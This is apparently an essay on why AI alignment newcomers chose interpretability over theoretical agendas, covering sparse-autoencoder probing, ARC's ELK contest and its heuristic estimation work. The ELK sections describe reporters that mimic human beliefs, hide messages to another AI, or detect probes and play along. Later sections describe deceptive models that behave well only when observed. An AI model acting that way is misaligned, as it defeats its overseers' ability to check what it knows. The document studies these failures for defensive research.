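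These shares are a poor measure of what newcomers wanted. MATS chooses its mentors first, then allocates places to them according to where its executives think an additional scholar would add the most. The mentors then pick their own scholars. Only about a quarter of the summer 2023 scholars had complete control over their research direction. The shares therefore depend heavily on which senior researchers had time for beginners and work to give them.

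The programme always had some theorists. MATS's *Summer 2022* page lists ARC and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute among the organisations that supplied its seven mentors, and the theorists John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy mentored in 2023. But mentors make the two explanations hard to separate, because a good mentor is both a reward for newcomers and a source of problems they can start on. In the winter of 2023–24, 95 per cent of mentors told MATS that an extra scholar would take time away from their own projects. An interpretability researcher could expect some finished experiments in return. A theorist with no bounded problem to give away could expect much less, and so had a reason not to mentor that was unrelated to status.

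### The sparse autoencoder boom and retreat

Sparse autoencoders became the most popular tool in the field. In *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024), Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers described their two main goals as scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and studying their basic science. Charbel-Raphaël, a critic of interpretability, later reviewed the 2023 attack on it and was more hopeful about the agenda, mainly because of sparse autoencoders.

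In 2025 the same Google DeepMind team reported that the tool had failed a test, in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues). They wanted a detector for harmful intent in user requests that would still work on unfamiliar ones. They trained it on 4,046 examples, some with jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get a model to ignore its safeguards. They then tested it on 3,850 examples from other sources, with jailbreaks it had never seen. They compared the tool with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's internal activity.

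The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. A detector that used one autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. A detector that used about 20 features could fit them, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar examples. Retraining the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activity. This probe did worse than one trained on the activity itself, which suggests that the reconstruction lost relevant information.

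Smith and colleagues did not think this result was enough to abandon the tool, but several other groups had found similar problems. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared sparse autoencoders with simple methods on a range of detection tasks. The simple methods could match sparse autoencoders even at finding flaws in datasets, which had looked like a strength. The two studies share some authors, including Nanda, so they are not fully independent. However, the researchers wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they "really wanted SAEs to win" but that each improvement disappeared once they found a strong method to compare it with.

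Google DeepMind's team gave less priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders and speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in them. The team went further in December 2025, when *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a move from ambitious reverse-engineering toward problems that matter directly for the safety of advanced AI, with progress measured on tasks researchers can run today. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gave an example from Anthropic. Researchers there were studying whether a Claude model could tell that it was being tested, and adding a pattern to the model's internal activity had worked better than more complex methods.

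About three years after Nanda's list appeared, the difficulty of the ambitious goal changed what the team worked on, but most of the people who joined the field had already arrived by then. Arb Research's estimate for sparse autoencoders was still rising in 2025. Difficulty seems to have influenced when researchers left more than whether they joined.

The episode also shows that an entry point does not always lead toward the final goal. Many of the problems newcomers solved in those years were bounded, and experts at the time counted the solutions as progress, but some of that work now looks less useful. A theoretical agenda could probably attract people in the same way with a list of 200 exercises that had little to do with its central problem.

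### Selection for visible progress

John Wentworth thinks the whole field works this way. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compared most alignment researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on ELK, learns why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob spends the same amount of time on debate and produces some toy results. His funders renew his grant because the results are easy to see, whereas it is very hard to measure whether they help anyone survive.

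This effect can be strong. Suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between a hard agenda and an easier one. Each year, 80 per cent of those on the easier agenda get results and stay, compared with 20 per cent on the hard one. After two years, 32 people remain on the easier agenda and 2 on the hard one, a sixteenfold difference, even though the newcomers had no initial preference and nobody looked down on the hard agenda.

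Selection of this kind takes time, however, and the ARENA students strongly favoured interpretability after only a short course. Wentworth's second explanation applies to people at this stage. A third newcomer, Carol, realises that ELK is hard because a system that tampers with its sensors can destroy the evidence that anything is wrong. She briefly wonders whether the problem could be solved without trusting the sensors, sees nowhere to begin, and flinches away to something easier. She may justify the choice afterwards, but usually she doesn't need to, because the people around her treat the easier work as useful.

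Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had made a related complaint in *How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge* (2022). For Soares, the hard bit is what happens when an AI system's abilities suddenly start to carry over to many new domains but its alignment does not. He reviewed about ten research plans and argued that most of them assume this problem away. He endorsed more work on interpretability, for example, but thought that researchers were aiming at "much lower and more achievable targets" than understanding a new kind of mind well enough to reshape it.

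Wentworth uses ELK as an example of a real core problem, but Soares includes it among the plans that miss the hard bit. Developers might train a second system to report what the first one knows, but if the first rapidly invents new abstract concepts, the second may no longer be able to interpret them. Soares compares this to reading the brains of mammals throughout evolution, doing well with the visual cortex, and then meeting a primate that has started to think about topology. If the second system does keep up, its developers have to make sure that it stays honest, so they face the original problem again. On Soares's view, then, adding people to ELK would not increase the number working on the hardest problem.

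Both arguments describe researchers avoiding hard problems, which all three explanations of understaffing predict. Alice might have left because ELK had no part small enough for her to start on, or because nobody could have solved it. She might also have been two years from a solvable problem's result when her grant ran out. Wentworth's story fits all three possibilities. Carol lacks a starting point and has friends who approve of the alternative, so we cannot tell which of the two decided her choice.

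Wentworth gives a mixed explanation. He believes that physicists and others with strong technical training often see right away where to start on the core problems, which implies that there are places to start but most newcomers can't see them. He also thinks that AI companies prefer accounts of the risk that let them keep building, which is closer to the fashion explanation. Soares says less about causes. His evidence is about the content of research plans, and researchers may choose an achievable target to help their careers or because nobody knows how to approach the ambitious one.

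### Replies from people who chose differently

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth took it as given that most researchers are looking in the wrong place. One reviewer answered that much of this behaviour is "correct prioritization by tractability". Wentworth had also blamed the shortage of capable people on recruitment through student clubs, and the reviewer thought the post was wrong about the technical background of MATS scholars. The programme's figures give the reviewer some support, since 28 per cent of scholars in the winter of 2023–24 had a doctorate or were studying for one. A second reviewer liked the account of flinching but pointed out that people can do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without trying to solve the central problem directly. A commenter under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* similarly argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have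 predicted how their theories would change the world.

People who do incremental work also expect it to remain useful. The commenter under *PSA* who counted a few hundred alignment researchers thought it would be "a huge mistake" to conclude that incremental progress does not help. In the same discussion, someone defending ARC's approach said that incremental work naturally becomes more exciting as AI improves, because the problems of current models come to resemble the long-run problems people worry about. That growing appeal would draw researchers away from theory even if theory had not lost status or become harder.

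Another participant blamed theory's slump on the difficulty of connecting it to language models, which is a more specific reason than fashion. Without that connection, a newcomer cannot check a theoretical result by experiment and has to rely on the judgement of a few experts with little time. This explanation fits formal corrigibility well, because that work starts from an idealised agent with explicit preferences. It fits ARC's work less well, because ARC studies neural networks, and the gap there is between the present state of the theory and a model large enough to matter.

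*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* is sceptical for a similar reason. It doubts heuristic arguments because almost all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, "often via dumb hacks and intuitions". The phrase "galaxy-brained" may have put people off by making the work sound ridiculous, but the argument behind it was about tractability. An agenda's low status can reflect what informed people believe about its prospects, in which case it is some evidence that the agenda is hard. Christiano, who thinks the community undervalues this kind of work, evidently believes this judgement is wrong.

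### Evidence that separates the causes

Apart Research's hackathons come closest to a controlled comparison. Each event is short and has a set theme, and hardly anyone gets a job or a mentor out of it, so these rewards cannot explain why interpretability drew three times as many people. Status might explain it, and so might enjoyment, which the fashion explanation leaves out. Charbel-Raphaël called interpretability a "honeypot" for junior researchers because it is an engaging introduction to the subject. The comparison isn't perfect, since good software made it easier to finish an interpretability project in the time available, but a hackathon on safety benchmarks also gives people a bounded task.

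First-person accounts of choosing an area are scarce, but Charbel-Raphaël has given an unusually frank one. He had a background in mathematics and machine learning, wanted to reuse it, and went into interpretability "without asking too many questions". It sounds as if he chose the field because it was easy for him to enter and because everyone else was choosing it. He also admitted that he had steered too many students into interpretability.

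The surveys from MATS suggest that pay is the reward that matters least. Former scholars said on average that they would have taken part for $2,160 a month, less than half of the $4,800 that the winter 2023–24 scholars received, and 35 per cent would have done it for nothing. But the surveys did not reach people who stayed away because of the money. The career obstacle that scholars mentioned most often was their publication record, which still worried 75 per cent at the end of the summer 2023 programme and over 60 per cent the following winter. The organisers thought the improvement was partly due to scholars choosing publishable projects more deliberately. A scholar who needs a paper in ten weeks has good reason to prefer an area where that is enough time, so here the reward of publishing has its effect through the entry points.

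An area with good entry points and low status would be a useful test of the fashion explanation, and technical work on AI governance in 2023 may be one. Charbel-Raphaël quoted the researcher Richard Ngo, who thought that somebody with no background could advance the frontier on certain governance questions within six months. Yet few of the newcomers Charbel-Raphaël described went into this work, and Rocket and colleagues acknowledged that MATS had concentrated on technical research "to the exclusion of governance". This suggests that solvable problems attract few people unless there are also mentors and places to go, as the fashion explanation predicts. But this is only one case, and newcomers may have stayed away because six months is a long time to wait for a first result, or because courses like ARENA attract people who want to work with models.

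On this evidence, entry points mostly determine which agendas a newcomer can seriously consider, while status, mentors and enjoyment influence the choice among those. Interpretability offered entry points as well as status, mentors and enjoyment. If so, better pay or more prestige would have little effect on an agenda with no entry points until somebody found problems that newcomers could work on.

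The retreat from sparse autoencoders is another test, because they lost prestige while their software and tutorials stayed available. It is too early to know how many people will leave. Google DeepMind's team, at least, planned other experiments on existing systems rather than turning to theory. It planned to compare models before and after further training, study models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpret models that reason at length.

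Interpretability as a whole has kept its appeal. *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, an unsigned analysis of applications to MATS for summer 2026, reports 604 applicants for eight interpretability groups, excluding Nanda's, which had a separate process. That is about 76 per group, more than in evaluations (about 64) or control and oversight (about 48). Mentors ranked 6.8 per cent of the interpretability applicants as candidates for a place, compared with 9.4 per cent in control and oversight. Mathematical skill was the strongest predictor of which interpretability applicants mentors ranked, so the field is recruiting many of the people a theoretical agenda would want.

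## Eliciting latent knowledge: an easy start and few who stayed

In early 2022 ARC offered cash prizes for ideas on ELK and received 197 proposals within two months. Neither of the other two agendas has had such a direct test of whether newcomers would work on it if given a task, a deadline and a judge. The meaning of the result depends on what the entrants were trying to do.

### The predictor and the reporter

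*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turned the story of the diamond into a machine-learning problem. The system guarding the vault contains a predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out actions whose predicted video they would rate highly. Many of the action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so the rating depends on the video alone. A plan that only makes the camera show a diamond therefore gets the same score as one that protects the diamond.

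To find out which plan they are looking at, the owners add a second output, called the reporter, to the network. It reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

The predictor uses its internal state *z* to predict a video *v*(*z*). The owners want a direct translator, which finds the diamond's location in *z* and puts it into human terms, giving the answer T(*z*). They may instead get a human simulator, which takes only the video and works out what a person watching it would believe, giving the answer H(*v*(*z*)). On the training cases, where people know the answer, T(*z*) = H(*v*(*z*)). If the people sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator matches their answers better because it copies the mistakes.

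Christiano and colleagues studied a simplified case in which the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend on which others. The human's diagram might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The direct translator would search the points for a diamond and convert its coordinates into one of the human's options. That translation is easy, but the predictor's concepts could differ much more from the human's. The ARC researchers did not expect real networks to be tidy Bayes nets, but they argued that a training method should at least work in such a simple case, and that messier cases would probably be harder.

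### Building and breaking

ARC's method is a game for two players, though one person can play both sides. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a world in which that training would produce a human simulator. The world can be unlikely as long as it is possible. If the builder cannot show that it is impossible, the proposal fails and the builder starts again.

One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool a second person who is watching, and then supply the training answers. Suppose there are a hundred weaknesses in the camera software that a human could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses 9. The watcher checks 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates the watcher gets this case wrong and a direct translator gets it right, so training should now favour the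 translator.

The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates a more careful watcher who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter catches number 9 and everything else the operator can devise, so it again scores as well as the translator. Later, the system running the vault corrupts the camera's memory using a fact about transistors that no human knows. The careful watcher would miss this, so the reporter misses it too.

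The builder might then use AI assistants to teach people the missing physics. But training a network to predict well could take much less computation than training assistants that can explain what it has learned. ARC wanted a method that adds only a little to the computation needed to train the system, so the builder cannot assume unlimited teaching.

Other proposals concern how the reporter computes its answer. One is to penalise it for using late parts of the predictor's computation, because the predictor works out the video last. A direct translator could stop once the predictor has worked out that the thief takes the diamond, while a human simulator would need the video. The breaker's counterexample is a thief who rigs the camera first, then takes the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but still uncertain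 whether the thief will take it. A reporter penalised for using late computation will therefore report what people will believe.

All of this happens on paper, so a newcomer needs no computer cluster or access to a large model, and can find out in an afternoon that an idea fails. ARC acknowledges that the method may overlook strategies that would work because of some structure real networks happen to have.

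Holden Karnofsky, who sat on ARC's board, thought the quick verdicts were an advantage. In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, he worried that alignment theorists could easily spend years on "fake progress" because they have no way to find out whether an insight matters. In the game, they could at least find out when an idea had failed. He also pointed out that players only have to make one move and can copy from several earlier ones, which is much less daunting than working on an open research problem.

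### The contest

Entrants could win a prize under the rules in ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022) without solving the problem. ARC offered $5,000 for any training strategy that handled all the counterexamples it had described so far, and $50,000 for a strategy it had not considered that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. ARC summarised the existing counterexamples as nine features that a difficult case could have. For example, the predictor could be arbitrarily more complex than the human's model of the world, and there might be no action that would reveal tampering after it had happened.

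ARC also made it easy to take part. Its staff promised to answer questions in public, "no matter how 'dumb' they are", and to comment on rough outlines. They said a major purpose of the contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. Karnofsky described it as mostly a way to find people ARC might hire.

Entries did not take long to produce. One of ARC's staff guessed that a promising candidate with a degree in mathematics or computer science, but no background in alignment, would need about 30 hours, including time to read and understand the problem. Karnofsky, who had almost no formal technical education, spent 20 to 30 hours. According to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, his proposals would have earned $15,000 if his seat on the board had not made him ineligible. In that first round, which covered entries sent before January 14, ARC counted 30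 distinct proposals from 25 people and paid eight of them a total of $70,000.

*ELK prize results* reports that ARC awarded prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 to 32 of 197 proposals and honourable mentions of $1,000 each to 24 more, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 prize. About one proposal in six won a prize, and the average prize was roughly $7,800.

ARC sorted about 90 per cent of the entries into families and gave a counterexample to each family. The table shows the families whose entries had not been ruled out by the original list of counterexamples.

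| Idea | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Reward the reporter if its answers help a second AI | The reporter hides messages to the second AI in its answers |
| Require answers to change smoothly as the world changes | The predictor's own internal state may not change smoothly |
| Let the reporter see only a few parts of the predictor | Those parts may reveal what people will believe before they reveal the truth |
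| Compress the predictor's state, keeping only what is needed for answers | The most compact version may be a description of what people would believe |
| Use the reporter to alter the predictor's state, then check that its other answers still make sense | The reporter detects the alteration and plays along |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | A stronger predictor may add a completely new way of predicting |
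| Have the predictor hand some of its work to a model of human reasoning | It can get useful work out of that model with a made-up story |

The largest award in the first round, $20,000, went to Sam Marks, whom ARC later listed for the idea about smoothness. In one example, a thief puts up a screen showing a film of the diamond in front of the camera, and does it twice as fast on each attempt. The camera catches the screen going up on the ninth attempt, but on the tenth it goes up between two frames. A direct translator gives nearly the same answers about both attempts, since nearly the same thing happened, while a human simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe". A penalty for sudden switches should therefore favour the translator. ARC replied that a predictor might store its picture of the world as a list of sentences. Inserting the word "not" would then barely change the list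 but greatly change the world it describes, so an honest reporter would have to switch suddenly too.

Some of the counterexamples were less conclusive. For the compression proposal, ARC wrote that it was unclear whether a network could compute the bad solution, and that the proposal seemed to make a bad reporter's task harder. An entrant could reasonably conclude that the idea had not been ruled out.

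ARC was happy with the turnout and surprised by the quality of the entries, which included several tricks and counterexamples that were new to its researchers. But most entries explored approaches the researchers had already considered, and the entries were more similar to each other than ARC had expected. Of the 29 listings of prizewinners, 16 were for the first idea in the table.

### Where the entrants went

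ARC had two researchers, Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, and *ARC is hiring* gave a goal of adding one or two more in early 2022. So most of the winners could not have joined even if they had wanted to.

Jacob Hilton, who won two awards in the first round, was one of three permanent members of ARC's theory team by 2023, according to *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*. He is the only named prizewinner among the five full-time researchers on ARC's staff page. When he joined, he already had a doctorate in set theory and had worked at OpenAI on training from human feedback and on interpretability, according to MATS's *Jacob Hilton*. He later became ARC's executive director.

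Several other winners turned to experiments. Hoagy Cunningham was the first author of one of the 2023 papers that made sparse autoencoders popular. Marks co-wrote a paper that year on how language models represent true and false statements, and later joined Anthropic. Beth Barnes founded METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Their careers are easy to follow because they became well known in AI safety, so we can't infer much from them about the entrants who went back to other jobs.

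Some winners already worked on alignment, including a team from Google DeepMind whose entry, *ELK contest submission*, had advice from the experienced researcher Rohin Shah. Both newcomers and people already in the field could therefore produce acceptable proposals, but the contest doesn't show how many of the 197 came from newcomers.

The contest also reached people who did not win prizes. One participant later recalled weekend retreats on ELK in Berkeley and guessed that at least a hundred people, and possibly five hundred, had engaged with the problem. The participant had invited a friend to come and work on it, and the friend stayed in Berkeley and moved into technical safety research at Anthropic, on a different subject. The contest seems to have worked rather well at bringing people into AI safety, but it has only one clear success in staffing ELK theory.

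### A first problem without a second

A simple lack of entry points cannot explain why few people stayed, because newcomers could start on ELK within weeks, and did. The other condition for an entry point is that experts would count a solution as progress, and it is less clear that the contest met it. ARC paid for the winning proposals and learned something from some of them, but most contained ideas its researchers already knew, and the researchers described a way for each family of ideas to fail.

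More seriously, ELK lacked a series of problems in which solving one helped with the next. An interpretability student who had explained one behaviour of a small model could use the same tools on another. An ELK entrant whose proposal had failed knew the problem better, but the next attempt was harder because it had to survive the new counterexample as well as all the old ones.

ARC invited people to email it about promising ideas after February 15, but it did not plan to spend time evaluating late proposals. One entrant tried to continue in public. *ELK sub note taking in internal rollouts* resumes the exchange at the counterexample about hidden messages, proposes an AI that keeps notes on the future state of the world as it plans, and asks readers to find the flaw.

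ARC might have created a path by giving partial credit. The participant who recalled the retreats suggested ranking proposals by how much they improved the chance of an honest reporter, instead of rejecting each one after a single counterexample. Researchers could then have built on a method that worked for nine kinds of predictor out of ten. But nobody knew which kinds of predictor were common, so entrants would have been arguing about probabilities they couldn't measure. Experiments could have supplied some of these probabilities, but the work would then have needed a laboratory.

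The shortage of jobs gives the fashion explanation some support. People arrived when there was money and attention, and most of them had no position to move into when the contest ended. But ARC's own researchers had salaries, time and a strong interest in succeeding, and they changed course too. In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress within a year, either toward a solution or toward a clear sense of why the problem was hard. By 2024, ARC's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* described most of the approaches in their original account as "alternatives that we are no longer pursuing". Low status cannot explain this change, since these researchers had chosen the problem themselves.

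This is decent evidence that the approaches were hard, but weaker evidence about the problem itself. If each of the 197 proposals took 30 hours, the contest took about 5,900 hours in total, or three years of one person's full-time work. So much agreement after so little effort suggests that people had found the obvious ideas, but we can't infer from it what twenty researchers would have found in five years.

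### The part that could be measured

While the theorists changed course, other researchers took ELK into the laboratory. In late 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues at Berkeley published a way to search a language model's internal activity for truth without telling it which answers are true. They take a question and write it out twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". A small detector reads the model's activity for each version and gives a probability that it is true. If the two probabilities are *p* and *q*, training minimises

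(*p* − (1 − *q*))² + min(*p*, *q*)².

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one, and the second penalises the detector when both are near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

The method avoids the problem of human labels but does not rule out the human simulator. A person watching the vault also believes exactly one of "the diamond is there" and "the diamond is gone", so a detector of human beliefs satisfies both terms. Researchers at Google DeepMind showed in 2023 that this kind of ambiguity occurs in practice. When they added an invented character's opinion to the text, the detector could track that opinion instead of the truth. Two of the researchers, Rohin Shah and Vikrant Varma, had worked on Google DeepMind's prize-winning entry.

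The non-profit research group EleutherAI also worked on the problem. Its *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* observes that the usual way to find out what a model knows is some variation on asking it. The researchers trained "quirky" models that made systematic mistakes whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt and answered normally otherwise. They then tested whether a detector could recover the right answer while the model was giving Bob's wrong one. Simple detectors usually could, even on questions harder than the ones they had been trained on.

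That last result bears on ELK because the first strategy Christiano and colleagues considered was to train on easy questions and hope for honest answers to hard ones. They noted that even the simplest approaches had not been explored thoroughly. But the experimenters knew the right answers to the questions that the quirky models had learned to answer wrongly, which is not true of the cases that matter in the vault.

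The honesty tests of 2025 have the same limitation. MASK, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses a neutral question to establish what a model believes, then tests whether the model says something else under pressure. Larger models knew more but were no more honest. The test only catches models that contradict their neutral answer, so it misses a model that answers even the neutral question with what a person would expect to hear rather than what it believes. In the experiments with secrets that Arb Research listed that year, the experimenters had planted the secrets themselves, so they could check whether they had extracted them.

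These researchers mostly worked on the part of ELK where the correct answers are known. This was sensible, because present-day models sometimes lie about things people can check, and a detector that fails on planted lies is unlikely to work on better ones. The work also gave newcomers something to build on, which the theory had not, because each experiment produced models, data and detectors that later ones could use. But success on these tests would not show that a method can tell a direct translator from a human simulator when both pass every check.

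### Whether the worst case has a solution

Some critics think ARC asked for something impossible. Suppose training picks whichever reporter scores lower on some measure, such as size. The human simulator's score depends only on how people think, so call it 100. The direct translator's score depends on the predictor. It might be 50 for a predictor that represents rooms and objects, and 10,000 for one that tracks individual atoms. Training then produces a direct translator for the first predictor and a human simulator for the second. ARC's rules let the breaker make the gap between the predictor's concepts and people's concepts as large as they like, so a measure of this kind always fails for some predictor. One critic argued after the contest that any solution has to assume something about the model's structure, so no solution can work for every model.

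Christiano and colleagues at ARC replied that the predictor has already inferred what happened, and a translator may be able to reuse that work, while a human simulator has to infer it from the video again. That advantage could grow with the size of the predictor. They found a counterexample to the simplest penalty on computing time but could not rule out that a cleverer version would work. They also doubted that the right translation would be unrecognisable. If aliens gave us the program that simulates our universe, they wrote, it might take us a few years to find ourselves in it, but once we had, the match could be obvious.

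An argument about obfuscation, the scrambling of a program so that nobody can tell how it works, shows how much the worst-case rule matters. ARC had rejected one group of proposals because a human simulator could be scrambled to escape detection. An entrant objected that the strongest known scrambling is so slow that a scrambled version of a standard encryption function would take centuries to run once. The reply was that scrambling multiplies the running time by a fixed factor, and the gap between the simulator and the translator could be larger than any fixed factor. The entrant accepted this as a counterexample under the rules but still expected the detector to win in practice. Both positions are reasonable, since a detector can fail in the worst case and still work in practice.

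When the results came out, one of ARC's researchers put the chance of a full worst-case solution at perhaps one in three. After about nine months, the team felt they had mostly ruled out a simple trick but had found nothing like a fundamental obstruction. They planned to continue until they found one or had gone a long time without progress. No impossibility proof followed. Later in 2022, in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano returned to the vault example and asked a narrower question, which was how to distinguish a prediction that the diamond will stay from a prediction that someone will fake the video. ARC moved to heuristic arguments to try to answer it.

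## Heuristic arguments before and after concrete problems

The estimate for pairs of primes first treated the two numbers in a pair as independent, then corrected for the connections between them. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of ARC proposed turning this kind of reasoning into an algorithm. The algorithm would take any formula, including a neural network, and a list of arguments about the formula's structure, and return the best estimate those arguments support. They listed properties the algorithm should have, such as giving an estimate for a sum that equals the sum of its estimates for the parts. They knew of no algorithm with all these properties and left finding one as an open problem.

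### From one neuron to many layers

A neuron in a simple network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the total follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation *s*. The average output is then exactly *s*/√(2π), or about 0.399*s*. Estimating this average by sampling is slow. The output's standard deviation is 1.46 times its mean, so averaging *N* random draws gives a relative standard error of 1.46/√*N*. A standard error of 1 per cent therefore takes about 21,000 draws, and one of 0.1 per cent takes about 2.1 million.

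One uses the presumption of independence when calculating *s*. For example, a neuron might have two normally distributed inputs, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 1. If nobody knows of a connection between them, their variances add up to 2, so *s* is about 1.41 and the estimate is 0.56. If someone then shows that the inputs have a correlation of 0.5, the variance rises to 3 and the estimate to 0.69. If the second input turns out to be always minus the first, the total and the estimate are both zero.

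The next layer's inputs are never negative, so their distribution is lopsided rather than normal. Skewness, the usual measure of lopsidedness, is 0 for a normal distribution and about 1.64 for the output of the neuron above. But the equally weighted sum of 256 independent outputs of this kind has a skewness of only about 0.10, because summing divides the skewness by the square root of the number of terms. In a wide network each neuron's total is therefore nearly normal, and the one-neuron formula gives a good estimate again.

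ARC uses cumulants to correct for the remaining error. The first cumulant of a quantity is its mean, the second is its variance, and the third and fourth describe its lopsidedness and the weight of its tails. For a normal distribution, every cumulant after the second is zero. Joint cumulants, such as covariance, the simplest one, describe how several neurons vary together. They are zero if some of those neurons are independent of the rest.

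Cumulant propagation carries these numbers through the network one layer at a time. Weighted sums are easy because cumulants follow an exact rule. If *X* and *Y* are independent, the third cumulant of *aX* + *bY* is *a*³ times that of *X* plus *b*³ times that of *Y*. If they are correlated, the rule adds terms for their joint cumulants. The cut-off at zero is harder because the output's exact cumulants depend on the whole distribution of the weighted sum. The method estimates them from the sum's first few cumulants and sets the higher ones to zero, which again applies the presumption of independence.

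ARC tested this on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) reports that, for wide networks with random weights, estimates made without running the network were more accurate than sampling, both in theory and in practice.

Deep networks are a problem because each layer's errors carry over to the next. Sampling avoids this because every run passes exact values from layer to layer, so extra layers make a run take more compute but hardly make it less informative. Tracking more cumulants would reduce the errors, but a layer of 256 neurons has about 65,000 covariances, 17 million third-order joint cumulants and over 4 billion fourth-order ones, counting duplicates. ARC acknowledged in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that its methods break down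 as networks get deeper.

### The agenda before 2025

A newcomer to this work in 2023 would have found few such calculations to do. The main task was to find the right definition of a heuristic estimator, and the properties it had to satisfy were still open to revision. Anyone proposing a definition needed the opinion of one of the few people who had thought about the question for a year.

ARC did offer prizes for some bounded questions. In 2023, it promised $5,000 for a solution to either of two problems about reconstructing matrices from partial information. But ARC later described its earlier prize problems as "more pedagogical or less central to our agenda", so a newcomer who solved one would not necessarily have advanced its main work.

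ARC opened a hiring round for theorists and then paused it in January 2024. Low status can reduce the number of applicants, but it doesn't explain why an employer stops taking them. A group with too little work to hand out would likely pause hiring, although ARC may also have been short of money or of time to supervise.

Dávid Matolcsi, who worked at ARC and left, wrote three posts on the obstacles facing its agenda. They cover finding explanations for what a trained network does, mechanistic anomaly detection (noticing when a model reaches a normal-looking output by an abnormal route), and estimating the probability of very rare failures. His objections therefore apply to most of what ARC hoped to achieve. Hilton (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, recommended the posts to readers who wanted to understand the case against ARC's plans. Detailed objections from someone who worked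 at ARC are some evidence that the agenda is understaffed because it is hard, and better evidence than a bare opinion. But the posts came out in early May 2025, before most of the concrete problems existed, and Michael Winer, a physicist at ARC, thinks they leave out much of the present agenda.

### A goal that produces problems

In 2025 ARC narrowed its goal to estimating a neural network's behavior more accurately than random sampling does. In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) credited this change with most of the year's progress, which Neyman called the fastest since first interning at ARC in 2022.

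The goal comes from a simple scheme for training safe models. Developers build a detector that labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or not, search for inputs that lead to catastrophic ones, and train the model not to produce them. They then need to know how often the model still fails. Sampling might only establish a failure rate of one in a million, which is far too high for a system that billions of people use for years. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* gives an example of how understanding the model could help establish a lower rate. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions to hold at once, and each has a probability below 10⁻¹⁰, then the catastrophe has a probability below 10⁻³⁰.

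That calculation assumes that the three conditions are independent, but a deceptive model might cause them to occur together. ARC therefore wants estimates that are "mechanistic". Nobody has defined the word exactly, but Winer's working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule also applies to each part of a model, to guard against parts that behave well only when observed.

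Winer illustrates the rule with prime factors. A number scores +1 if it has an even number of them and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score of all the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 520 scores of +1 and 480 of −1, for a total of 40. A sampler divides by 1,000 and gets 0.04. A mechanistic estimator presumes that the two scores are equally common and that one number's score gives no information about another's. Its expected total for the unchecked numbers is therefore zero, so it divides the same 40 by 2³⁰ and gets 0.00000004. The true average is within a few hundred-thousandths of zero, so the mechanistic estimate is much closer here.

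The matching sampling principle, in the version Winer uses, is the conjecture that for any architecture and any level of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over random instances of that architecture. Every architecture therefore gives researchers a new problem with a clear standard to meet. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) covers several of these problems together, including the region where random half-spaces overlap, the number of solutions to a random logic puzzle, and the permanent of a random matrix, a relative of the determinant that is much harder to compute.

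Winer calls this research "extremely parallelizable" and well suited to academics who each know one class of functions. One could extend the work on MLPs to transformers, another could study Turing machines, and a third a system from condensed matter physics. He also says ARC still learns something important from every new architecture. If so, these problems are true entry points, because a newcomer can start on one quickly and the experts want the answer.

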